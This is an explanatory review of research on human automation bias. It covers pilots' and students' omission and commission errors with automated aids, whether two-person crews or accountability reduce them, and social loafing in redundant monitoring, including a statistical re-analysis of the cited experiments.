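# Automation bias in crews and individuals: the effects of teamwork and accountability

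## What errors do automated aids cause, and how are they measured?

Automation bias is using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. An automated aid is a device or program that monitors a situation, reports events or recommends actions, while a person remains responsible for the decision. Examples include the warning computer in an airliner and software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The standard definition comes from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in simulated flights, which treats automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot using this heuristic, or mental shortcut, reads the computer's message instead of the engine gauges, and the message is usually right.

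Much of the early research concerned aviation, and later work covered medicine, military systems and AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Accountability here means expecting to have to justify one's conduct or results to someone else.

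In most highly automated workplaces, more than one person can help monitor the system. But virtually all the early experiments tested people alone at a screen, as the psychologist Linda Skitka noted in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on several years of this research. The results from those participants are the baseline for judging whether working with others or being held accountable makes any difference.

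### Omission and commission errors

An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of an aircraft on autopilot that drifts from its planned altitude. No alert sounds, and the pilot does nothing, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the altitude in the flight plan.

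A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite better information that contradicts it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

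People also make such mistakes without an automated aid. In a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues recount, an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. An aid therefore does not necessarily cause every error people make while using it, and an experiment needs an unaided group to show how many errors it does cause.

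The definition also requires that contradicting evidence was available. If a pilot obeys a wrong instruction and nothing on the flight deck contradicts it, the pilot has made a mistake, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias. Some recent measurements are looser. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets with the general public, counted following incorrect advice as automation bias. In its harder rounds, one feature was entirely hidden, so respondents could not verify the advice by eye.

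Complacency, often used as a synonym for automation bias, means too little monitoring of a system that usually works. A complacent operator may go months without an error because the system gives no trouble, whereas automation bias appears in a decision. The two overlap when someone accepts an aid's advice without cross-checking it against the underlying data or instruments. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, regard this kind of automation bias as directly equivalent to complacency in monitoring.

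Some critics object to the word "complacency" because it blames the operator. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) examines software that prompts radiologists to look again at parts of a mammogram. The software increased errors by some readers on some cases, even where readers reported mistrusting it. The paper suggests several ways readers could miss a cancer without being complacent. Explaining away false prompts leaves less time to search the rest of the image. A reader with a borderline case may also wait to see whether the software marks it, when the same reader working alone would have recalled the patient to be safe.

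### The W/PANES task

Skitka's laboratory experiments used W/PANES (Workload/PerformANcE Simulation), a computer task that NASA's Ames Research Center developed to imitate the monitoring and tracking involved in flying a commercial aircraft. Participants attend to all four quadrants of the screen at once.

- Tracking (top right): the participant uses a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft aligned with a moving circle. This never stops, and it demands the most constant attention.
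- Waypoints (bottom right): a pink square crosses a map from left to right. When it touches a red or blue triangle, the participant presses the button for that color, as if radioing a position to the ground.
- Gauges (bottom left): when a gauge moves into its red zone, the participant presses the button for that gauge. When three do so together, the correct response is a single reset button. After 10 seconds without a response the gauge returns to normal, and the participant has missed the event.
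- The automated monitoring aid (top left): messages announce events and recommend which button to press.

The experimenters tell participants that the aid is not completely reliable and may miss events or give faulty directives, but that the gauges and the map are 100% accurate. Participants therefore have enough information to know that the instruments are right whenever the aid disagrees with them.

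### The same events with and without an aid

The basic experiment, which Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, tested 80 undergraduates working alone. Half had the aid and half had only the instruments. After two practice runs, each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all: 22 waypoints, 22 triple-gauge resets and 56 single-gauge events. The aid was silent on six of these events, gave a wrong directive on another six and was correct on the remaining 88.

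| Average per participant | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 ordinary events | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not report | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong directives followed, of 6 | does not apply | 3.92 |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The omission result is the strongest evidence here that the aid itself causes errors. Both groups faced the same six events on the same instruments with no prompt, and the people who had grown used to prompts missed about 41% of them, against 3% for the others. (Skitka's text also gives the aided group an accuracy of 65% on these six events, which does not fit the mean of 2.44. The share of wrong directives that people followed happens to be 65%.)

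Any button press, right or wrong, counted as noticing the event. This lenient scoring may partly explain why unaided students scored almost perfectly on these six events but only 82% on the ordinary ones. Both groups were scored the same way, so the comparison between them is still valid.

Aided participants followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. This commission figure is a base rate, not a measured effect of the aid, because unaided participants received no directives and so can't serve as a comparison group. The rate is still high. Only one aided participant followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six.

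Even so, the aided group did better overall. Its members gained about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6 on the twelve where the aid failed, for a net gain of 5. A student who obeyed every message and never checked a gauge could have scored 88, which is more than the unaided average. Following a good aid is therefore usually sensible, but whether the gain is worth it depends on how serious the errors are in the few cases where the aid fails. A tally like this doesn't measure severity, since missing a waypoint call and shutting down a healthy engine each count as one error.

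People can also err by rejecting an aid's advice when it is right. This is called under-reliance, whereas over-reliance is accepting the advice when it is wrong. Someone who ignored the W/PANES aid altogether would make no commission errors but would lose the gain on the other 88 events. An arrangement that cuts commission errors therefore has to be judged on both over-reliance and under-reliance.

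The students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, yet they still followed most of its wrong advice. On average, they guessed that it reported 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were accurate, when both figures were 94%. Those who thought it gave more bad directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Students with and without the aid rated the task equally difficult, and their tracking did not differ.

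### Not looking, or looking and discounting

A person may press a button that a perfectly accurate gauge shows to be wrong because they never look at the gauge. Skitka calls this a "short-circuited analysis", and on this account omission and commission errors are both failures of vigilance. The person may also look, see the conflict and discount the gauge in favor of the computer. Jovchevski and colleagues have recently renamed these two patterns weak and strong automation bias. They argue that weak bias resembles negligence, because the person doesn't consult readily available evidence, while strong bias is deference to a machine's authority, because the person follows the aid despite knowing about the contradiction. They cite the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq War, which shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three aircrew. The operators had acted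 on the system's threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect.

Anything that makes people look may help those who do not look. But better displays and reminders will do little for people who look and discount what they see, and Skitka thought that remedies for this would be very difficult to construct.

W/PANES scores could not answer this question because they record only button presses, so Skitka wrote scenarios that told participants what the instruments showed. In one, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges showed engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied between 50%, 80% and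 a top level that the report gives as 90% in some places and 99% in others, and the airport was either close by or far away. Siding with the computer scored +1 and siding with the gauges scored −1. Because the design was balanced, a student who cared only about reliability would average zero.

The mean score was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students chose it, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. Scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which suggests that some students leaned toward gauges and others toward computers. But the students did not generally discount the gauges, and Skitka concluded that commission errors in W/PANES come from not looking at them.

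Two further scenarios, about an overheating car (69 students) and a nuclear reactor (61 students), gave means of −0.01 and 0.04. In both, one source indicated a need to act and the other indicated carrying on as before. Students showed a different bias here, tending to side with whichever source indicated action. In the reactor scenario, they averaged 0.36 toward the computer when it recommended a shutdown and 0.38 toward the gauges when the gauges indicated one. The directives in W/PANES were also instructions to act, so some of the commission errors there may reflect a preference for action more than any attitude to computers.

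In the scenarios, the preference for the computer disappears when both readings are printed on the page with a percentage beside each and there is no joystick to hold. This supports the "not looking" account only by elimination, because nobody was observed failing to look. Manzey and colleagues came closer to observing it. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants had to click to reveal the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, so the log recorded who had checked what. In the second experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and the experimenters then stopped the simulation and asked participants what they had seen.

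Of 88 engineering students, 11 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened every one but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. Manzey and colleagues call the pattern in the group of four "looking but not seeing" and add it as a third explanation for following wrong advice. Their first experiment also supports this explanation. In it, 11 of the 18 people who followed wrong advice had made all the necessary checks, but they spent no longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the advice. The participants who caught the error slowed down sharply at those readings.

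These are only eleven people, all of them students. Still, outright discounting looks rare in this setting, and a completed cross-check is weak evidence that the person took in the result. Having seen the aid fail mattered more. Of the 44 students who had already seen it make a mistake, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

The discounting account still has some support. An experiment on accountability that Skitka's group published in 2000 found evidence of both patterns, although Jovchevski and colleagues report that the link it found between commission errors and a belief in computers' superior judgment was relatively weak. Research on AI is similarly mixed. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 participants checked annotations labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong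 suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which fits the idea of saved attention. They were also less likely to do so when they held more favorable attitudes to AI, which fits the idea of deference.

Studies of AI advice tend to measure automation bias more narrowly than the cockpit experiments did. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a common method, which is to count the cases where a person makes a correct first judgment and then abandons it for wrong advice from the system. This isolates the effect of the advice, but the person has already examined the evidence before the advice arrives, so the most common cockpit failure, never looking, has little chance to occur. Such studies can also miss omission errors entirely. *What is Human in Judgment?* could not assess them because its respondents had no opportunity to correct anything before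 they received advice. Results from these studies apply to commission errors and don't show whether people would notice what an AI system fails to mention.

### Why a second person or accountability might help

Adding a second person could reduce the number of missed events. Students working alone with the W/PANES aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to report. If two people each missed events at that rate, and independently of each other, both would miss the same event only about one time in six. A second person also raises the chance that somebody notices when a directive conflicts with the gauges. Psychologists have long found that the presence of other people strengthens whatever response is dominant in a situation, so if a trained operator's dominant response is to watch the instruments, a partner's presence should make the operator watch them more closely.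 But the two people may not miss events independently, because both see no alert from the aid and each may assume that the other is reading the gauges.

Skitka's explanations for automation bias, as Aviation Today reports them, include social loafing, which is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. She suggests that people treat the computer as a member of the team and loaf in the same way. The W/PANES questionnaires are consistent with this. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and waypoints tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The correlations could also arise because students who had relied on the aid later described their behavior accurately. But if off-loading responsibility is part of the cause, accountability gives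 people a reason to stop doing it. Someone who expects to explain a decision has a reason to read the gauge before pressing the button, because "the computer told me to" is a poor justification when an accurate gauge was on the same screen.

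## Do two-person crews make fewer of these errors than individuals?

A crew is two or more people who operate one system together and can talk to each other, such as the two pilots of an airliner. In the main experiment comparing crews with individuals, pairs of students using the W/PANES aid did not make significantly fewer errors than students working alone. A companion study found the same errors among two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. These results suggest that a second person does not catch most of what the first one misses. A smaller benefit is still possible, because the student experiment was too small to detect one reliably.

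### The student experiment

Skitka's group recruited 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in 48 two-person crews. After a five-minute practice session, each individual or crew completed four simulated flights with the automated monitoring aid. The aid failed to report six events and gave a wrong directive six other times. Everyone heard the same warning about the aid's reliability as in the earlier experiment.

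In each crew, the experimenters chose one student at random to be the pilot, who did the steering and pressed all the buttons. The other student was the co-pilot. Both learned every task, and the experimenters told both that they were responsible for monitoring. The co-pilot also had a sheet of 75 multiplication problems with two-digit numbers, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio duties. Students working alone did the same steering and button pressing as a crew's pilot. The experiment therefore tests the effect of adding a part-time observer to a lone operator, where the observer can prevent an error only by telling the pilot about it.

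The group also varied the training and the display. One third of the crews and individuals heard the usual instructions, which mentioned that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments. Another third heard that they must check every directive. The remaining third heard this too, along with an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid both. Half of all crews and individuals also saw the word "Verify" next to each directive on the screen. This made 12 combinations of crew size, training and prompt, with about eight crews or individuals in each.

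Averaged over all conditions, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Almost 80% made two or more commission errors. Having a co-pilot made no detectable difference to either kind of error. Of the factors the experimenters varied, only training had a significant effect, and only on commission errors.

The NASA report gives only these combined averages, not separate figures for crews and individuals. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000), the journal article about the experiment, concluded that teams and solo performers were "equally likely" to make both kinds of error. The statistics don't support a claim that strong, because a test that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one. How much this matters depends on how large a difference the second person could have made.

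### How much should a second person help?

Suppose one person misses an unreported event with probability *p*. If two people watch and their misses are independent, both miss the event with probability *p*². If we use the combined average of 1.85 misses in six events as the rate for one person, *p* is 1.85/6, or about 0.31, and *p*² is about 0.095. A crew of two independent observers would then miss an average of 0.57 events out of six, instead of 1.85.

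The same reasoning applies to commission errors if a crew rejects a wrong directive whenever either member notices that it conflicts with the instruments. One person follows a wrong directive 3.25 times out of six, or about 54% of the time. Two independent people would both miss the conflict about 29% of the time, or 1.76 times out of six.

Whether the experiment could have detected gains of this size depends on its statistical power, the chance of a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. The experiment compared 48 crews with 48 individuals, and omission errors had a standard deviation of 1.81. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 × 1.81 × √(2/48), or roughly one error out of a possible six.

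| | Omission errors (of 6) | Commission errors (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for crews and individuals combined | 1.85 | 3.25 |
| Expected for two independent people | 0.57 | 1.76 |
| Expected reduction | 1.28 | 1.49 |
| Smallest reduction with an 80% chance of detection | about 1.0 | about 1.1 |

If crews had made 1.28 fewer omission errors than individuals, an experiment of this size would have shown a significant difference about 93% of the time. If anything, 1.28 understates the difference expected from independent observers, because it is based on the average of 1.85 errors, which already includes the crews. If crew members had watched independently, individuals would have needed to average about 2.6 errors and crews about 1.1 to produce that combined average, and a gap that wide would have been even easier to detect. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the two students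 in each crew did not act as independent observers with equal chances of catching each event.

The experiment is poor evidence against a smaller benefit from crews. If crews had made a quarter fewer omission errors (about 1.4 instead of 1.85), the experiment would have had only about a one in four chance of producing a significant difference. An airline that already has two pilots on the flight deck would value a reduction of that size.

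The figure of 0.57 also depends on all six events being equally easy to miss. Suppose instead that 80% of people missed each of two hard events and about 6% missed each of the other four. An individual would still miss 1.85 events on average. But two independent people would both miss each hard event 64% of the time, and the crew's average would be 1.30. The expected gain would fall from 1.28 errors to 0.55, even though neither person was trying less hard. In general, the chance that both people miss an event is *p*² plus the variance of the miss rates across events, where *p* is now the average rate.

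The W/PANES events could well have differed in how easy they were to notice. In the earlier experiment, the six unreported events were two waypoints, two single gauges and two cases of three gauges entering the red zone together, and three red gauges are presumably easier to notice than one. A crew can therefore do worse than the *p*² figure without its members making less effort.

Differences in how careful people are raise the average chance that both crew members miss an event only when partners resemble each other. If careful and careless people pair up at random, that chance is still *p*², where *p* is the average chance that an individual misses the event. It rises if careful people tend to work with each other, because the pairs of careless people miss so many events. Two airline pilots with the same training and the same years of experience with a reliable warning system may be similarly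 careful or careless.

To allow for differences between events, researchers can combine the records of two people who worked alone and count an event as missed only if both missed it. These artificial pairs face the same easy and hard events as real crews, but their members cannot influence each other. If real crews miss more events than the artificial pairs, the cause must be how crew members share the work or affect each other.

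### What may have limited the co-pilot's help

The co-pilots were handicapped because they couldn't watch the gauges while doing arithmetic. If a co-pilot missed 70% of the unreported events and the pilot missed 31%, the two would jointly miss about 1.3 out of six even if their misses were independent. That is about half an error fewer than the pilot alone, which is again too small a gain for the experiment to have detected reliably. Real co-pilots also have other duties, so the handicap is realistic, but the result applies to a busy second person and not to someone whose only job is to watch.

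A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to get the pilot to act. Within the 10 seconds that a gauge stayed in the red zone, the co-pilot had to look up, see it and speak, and the pilot had to press the right button. If the warning came too late, the crew missed the event even though the co-pilot had seen it. The co-pilot had even less chance to help when the aid gave a wrong directive, because the pilot did not have to wait for the co-pilot's agreement. A pilot who obeyed the aid at once made the error before the co-pilot could compare the directive with the gauges.

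These details matter when people apply the result elsewhere. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based personnel selection, cites the experiment as a comparison of "joint decision-making in crews" with a single decision-maker, and as evidence that team decision-making does not reduce automation bias. But the W/PANES crews made no joint decision, since one student acted and the other helped to watch. Two recruiters who must agree before rejecting the software's recommendation, or before accepting it, are in a different position.

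A partner's presence may also have changed how the pilot behaved. The presence of others strengthens a person's dominant response, and Skitka expected a partner to make the pilot more vigilant because she assumed that this response was watching the instruments. Her earlier results suggest another possibility, because students with the aid had scored about what they would have scored by obeying it every time. If the dominant response had become waiting for the aid's messages and obeying them, a partner would have strengthened that habit instead.

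Skitka's review of the literature gives other reasons to doubt that a second person helps. Other people are often distracting, and some studies found that their presence worsened performance on unfamiliar or complex tasks. The students had practiced W/PANES for only five minutes, so it may still have been unfamiliar to them. Social loafing could also have reduced each person's effort. Any of these effects could have offset the advantage of having a second person monitoring, and a count of the crew's errors shows only the net result.

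The experiment can't show whether the aid was the reason that a partner made so little difference, because no crews or individuals worked without it. *Always in (partner) action?* (Stasch, Mack and Hilla, 2025) provides part of that comparison. Its participants, nearly all of them officer cadets at a German military university, did a similar simulated flight task without an automated monitor. The task combined steering with a joystick, watching gauges and lights, answering radio messages and managing fuel. The analysis covered 38 people, who first worked alone and later in pairs. In each pair, both partners steered, but only one could respond to the other three tasks. The second partner could help with those only by talking.

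Participants performed better in pairs, although the improvement depended on the task and on whether the researchers had told them to put steering first or to treat all the tasks equally. A partner who can only talk may therefore still help. However, everyone had completed 20 trials alone before joining a partner, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Stasch and colleagues also cite earlier research in which teams communicated less when their workload was high, possibly to cope with it. If that happens on a flight deck, the pilot is least likely to hear the second person's observations during the busiest minutes.

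### Training and prompts to verify

Training was the one thing in the student experiment that appeared to help, and it helped only with commission errors.

| Training | Average commission errors (of 6) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: you can check the aid's directives | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| Instruction: you must check every directive | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Explanation of both errors, plus the instruction to check | 2.59 | 1.72 |

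Students who heard about the errors followed about a third fewer wrong directives than students with ordinary training, but they still followed 43% of them. Skitka reports that this group also did significantly better than students who were only told that they must verify, and that neither this instruction alone nor the "Verify" prompt had any effect.

Skitka reports *F* = 12.80 for the effect of training, which does not fit the numbers in the table. *F* compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, and with 32 crews or individuals in each group, the averages and standard deviations give an *F* of only about 3.8. (The top half of that ratio is 12.6, so the printed value may come from the wrong line of the computer output.) An *F* of 3.8 is still significant at the 5% level. Skitka's follow-up test, Tukey's test, requires a gap of about 1.1 errors between two groups.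 The gap between the explanation and ordinary training is 1.25, which passes, but the gap between the explanation and the bare instruction to verify is 0.72, which does not. The experiment therefore gives reasonable support for explaining the errors to people instead of giving them ordinary training, but much weaker support for the claim that an explanation works better than a bare instruction to verify.

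The instruction to verify may also have had some effect. Students who received it made 0.53 fewer commission errors than those with ordinary training, but groups of 32 are too small to distinguish a difference like that from chance. The prompt "Verify" appeared with every directive, right or wrong, so it gave no clue about which ones needed checking, and people soon stop noticing a label that is always there.

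Published accounts differ on which errors the training reduced. The abstract of a 1998 conference paper on the experiment reports a reduction in omission errors, while the NASA report and Skitka's journal article report a reduction in commission errors. The later accounts are more credible because the NASA report gives the averages for each group and states separately that training had no effect on omissions.

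It also makes sense that commission errors would be easier to reduce. A wrong directive appears at a definite moment, so someone who remembers the training can look at the gauge before pressing the button. To catch an event the aid doesn't report, a person has to keep scanning the instruments through long periods when nothing is wrong, which is tedious even for someone who knows about omission errors. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped with omissions, because it appeared only when the aid reported something.

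Skitka told Aviation Today that there were no quick and easy answers to automation bias, but that pointing out the potential errors during training was the most immediate step available. Her students began their flights shortly after the training, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. It also counted errors only where the aid had failed. A student who came to distrust every directive would have scored well on the six wrong ones, and the results do not show whether the training led anyone to reject correct directives or respond to them too slowly.

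### Professional crews and the false engine fire

Students with five minutes of practice might be bad at working as a crew, but airline pilots train to work in pairs, with defined roles and standard procedures. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues therefore ran a parallel study with professional pilots at NASA Ames, published in 2001 as *Air Crews and Automation Bias*. They used a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of the work of a flight deck. According to Skitka, automation bias was a problem in these crews too.

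Skitka, who co-wrote the pilot study, said that its simulation tested two-person crews without a one-person control group, though a 2010 review describes the study as a comparison between crews and individuals. She added that her group ran the student experiment mainly to supply the missing comparison. The pilot study can therefore show that trained crews make these errors, but not that they make as many as solo pilots would have in the same flights, because the solo figures come from an earlier study with other pilots.

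In the 1998 study, both the crews and the solo pilots received a false message of an engine fire in simulated flights. According to Aviation Today, the displays closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400, and the message appeared on the system that alerts pilots to engine faults. Nearly all the pilots acted on the message, though they later called it insufficient.

The pilots' false memories may explain this contradiction. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots in both studies "remembered" several other indicators confirming the fire and cited them to justify the shutdown, though none had been present. A pilot who believes that other indicators supported the message sees no conflict between the principle and the shutdown.

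Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and suggests that experience can make it worse. Experienced pilots know what an engine fire looks like on their instruments, so when one sign of fire appears, they may see the rest of the pattern because they expect it. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" that Manzey and colleagues found among students. But the pilots gave their accounts after the event. They may have misread the instruments at the time, or barely looked and filled in the missing signs later, when they had to make sense of what they had done.

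A second pilot offers some protection in either case, as long as this pilot checks the engine instruments and reports that the other signs of fire are missing. But both pilots have learned the same pattern and seen the same message. If each expects the other signs, each may believe they are there, and a pilot who asks "Did you see it too?" may get a sincere but mistaken yes. A crew would probably do better to read out the actual value on each instrument before shutting anything down.

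An engine fire also leaves little time for cross-checking. Mosier describes a 2007 study in which pilots had to diagnose problems from indicators that sometimes contradicted each other. When the indicators conflicted, pilots took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it, as a good cross-check requires. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. This suggests that a second pilot may be too rushed to make the check that the first one skipped, although the study did not compare crews with individuals.

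Accidents show that both members of a real crew can overlook the same discrepancy. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 operated by the French airline Air Inter crashed into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg. According to the account Mosier quotes, the pilots apparently intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, for which the setting was "−33". But the autopilot was in a different mode, where the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft descended at almost exactly that rate. This was not a commission error, since no aid had given the pilots wrong advice. It does show how one display can mislead two people at once, because the setup for the wrong descent looked very much like the setup for the right one.

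We can't tell from one crash how often a second pilot notices such a problem in time, because flights where this happens land safely and attract little attention. The usual division of labor also limits what the second pilot can catch. Mosier notes that in the standard landing routine, one pilot looks out of the window while the other monitors the instruments. This is a sensible way to cover both, but only one pilot is then in a position to notice that the instruments contradict the automation.

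## Do people check an automated system less when someone else is checking it too?

In most experiments that have measured this, people check an automated system less when someone else is checking it too. In one, people who believed that a partner was monitoring the same automated process cross-checked it about 25% less often than people who monitored it alone. In another, people with a partner found 25% fewer of the automation's failures than people working alone. The difference shrank or disappeared when people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory sessions at one university, the Technische Universität Berlin, so the size of the effect in real workplaces is uncertain.

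These experiments study human redundancy, in which more than one person does the same check so that one can catch what another misses. The partners work separately and cannot talk, so they are not a crew. The experiments are therefore a poor model of a flight deck, but the cause of a result is easier to find. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, point out that the W/PANES crew experiment did not directly measure each person's monitoring, so it could not show whether anyone was making less effort.

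### Why a partner might change someone's effort

Psychologists knew about social loafing long before automated aids existed. In rope-pulling tests that Ringelmann published in 1913, pairs fell 7% short of their members' combined ability, groups of three fell 15% short and groups of eight fell 51% short. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) recounts these tests and a 1974 follow-up by Ingham and colleagues. Groups can fall short because their members pull at different moments, so the follow-up had people pull alone while believing that others were pulling with them. Their effort still fell for imaginary groups of two and three, but it did not fall further for larger ones.

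The most influential explanation is Karau and Williams's Collective Effort Model, from 1993. In this model, people work hard in a group only if they expect their effort to improve their own performance, their performance to improve the group's, and the group's performance to bring a result they care about. They work less hard if their effort seems dispensable, for example because a partner will catch the failure anyway. They also work less hard if nobody can identify who did what, because then nobody gets credit for being careful or blame for being careless.

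A partner can also increase effort. Skitka expected crews to be more vigilant because of social facilitation, the effect of other people's presence. In social compensation, people work harder to make up for a partner who seems unable or unwilling to do the job. They do this mainly when the result matters to them. A person may therefore work harder with a partner who has a bad reputation than with one who has a good reputation.

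### Sagan's argument against adding people

Engineers add spare components because independent components rarely fail together. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether this works for people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to add guards and patrols at American nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, partly because each guard might leave unpleasant duties to the others.

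In Sagan's numerical example, as Cymek and colleagues describe it, each added person lowers everyone's individual reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three do better than one person, but adding more people makes the team less reliable, until it does worse than one person alone.

The turning point depends heavily on what "15%" means. Suppose a lone monitor catches 90% of problems and people's misses are independent. The table shows the share of problems that at least one person catches, first if each added person lowers everyone's catch rate by 15 percentage points, and then if each lowers it by 15% of its current value.

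| Number of people | Loss of 15 percentage points each time | Loss of 15% of the current rate each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| 4 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 95.8% |

With the larger loss, five people do worse than one, but with the smaller loss a group must reach eleven before it does worse. If effort stops falling after the third person, as it did in the 1974 rope-pulling study, each further person helps. Adding people can therefore backfire, as Sagan argues, but whether it does depends on how much their effort falls.

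Suppose a person catches a share *d* of problems when working alone, and *kd* when working with a partner. Two partners who catch problems independently together catch 2*kd* − *k*²*d*², which is more than *d* only if *d* is below (2*k* − 1)/*k*². If each person's rate falls by 15% with a partner, a pair catches more than one person working alone unless that person already catches about 97% of problems. If the rate falls by 25%, the limit is 89%. If it falls by half, a pair can never do better than one person.

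### The Berlin experiments on parallel checks

The Berlin group measured this loss in a simulated control room, which was for a chemical plant in its 2013 and 2016 experiments. In the 2016 version, participants do three jobs at once. They calculate how much of each chemical to order, open and close valves to change the coolant, and monitor an automated system that controls a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displays a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. Participants can verify the diagnosis by clicking to reveal two readings. If it is wrong, they switch the chamber to manual control. If they don't click within five seconds, the chamber disappears and another one follows shortly. Because the readings stay hidden until someone clicks, the log records who checked which diagnosis.

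In the first experiment in the series, Domeinski, Wagner, Schoebel and Manzey (2007) compared people who believed they were monitoring alone with people who believed a crewmate was doing the same check. According to Cymek and colleagues, the second group made significantly fewer cross-checks and had a higher risk of missing a failure.

Bertović describes a 2011 study by Marold that varied what participants heard about their partner. Participants loafed when they heard that the partner was motivated, or heard only that they shared the responsibility. They put more effort into the task when they heard that the partner might be loafing. The partner was imaginary, so only the participants' beliefs could have made the difference. This fits social compensation well, and it means that people may check least when they work with a colleague whom everyone trusts to catch mistakes.

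Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, assigned 46 people to three groups. One group worked alone, a second believed that a crewmate was monitoring in parallel, and a third believed this but also expected the experimenters to track each person's monitoring and give feedback on it. The second group cross-checked the automation significantly less than the other two and was more prone to miss failures that occurred without warning, an effect that expecting feedback reduced.

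These results showed that individuals loaf, but two people who each do less may still do more together than one person. The early experiments could not settle whether pairs do better, because people working alone performed close to the maximum, which left pairs almost no room for improvement.

### How much do two people cover between them?

The 2016 experiment directly compared pairs with individuals, using 36 participants, all but one of them students. Partners sat at adjacent workstations with a partition between them, and the experimenters told them not to talk. Each partner was solely responsible for the chemicals and the coolant, but they shared the monitoring. They were told that only the team's performance would count, and that if one of them caught an error, both would get credit but the other would not be alerted. These instructions made each person's check both dispensable and anonymous,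 the conditions under which the Collective Effort Model predicts the most loafing.

The session had 144 monitoring trials and lasted about 48 minutes. The experimenters counted a trial as covered by a pair if at least one partner had opened both readings.

| | Trials fully checked (of 144) | Trials left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 31.72 |
| One person with a partner | 84.56 | 59.44 |
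| Both partners combined | 125.00 | 19.00 |
| Two independent people at the solo rate (calculated) | 137.0 | 7.0 |

The last row uses the same reasoning as the *p*² benchmark for crews. A person working alone skipped 22% of the trials, so two such people would both skip about 5%, or 7 trials. A second person could have added nearly 25 checked trials. In the real pairs, the second person added almost 13, so reduced effort removed about half the possible gain.

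The abstract goes further and suggests that loafing can "fully compensate" for the expected gain, because the difference between 125.00 and 112.28 was not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to support this conclusion. The published test result (*F* = 1.91) implies a 95% confidence interval for the pairs' advantage of roughly −6 to +31 trials, which includes both no advantage and the full 25 trials that two independent people would have added. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis appears to have counted each pair's score twice. The test has 34 degrees of freedom, as it would with 36 separate scores.

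The evidence that individuals reduced their effort is stronger, though also imprecise. People with a partner made 27.7 fewer full checks (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 53). The experiments of 2007 and 2013 had also found a reduction, which makes this result more convincing.

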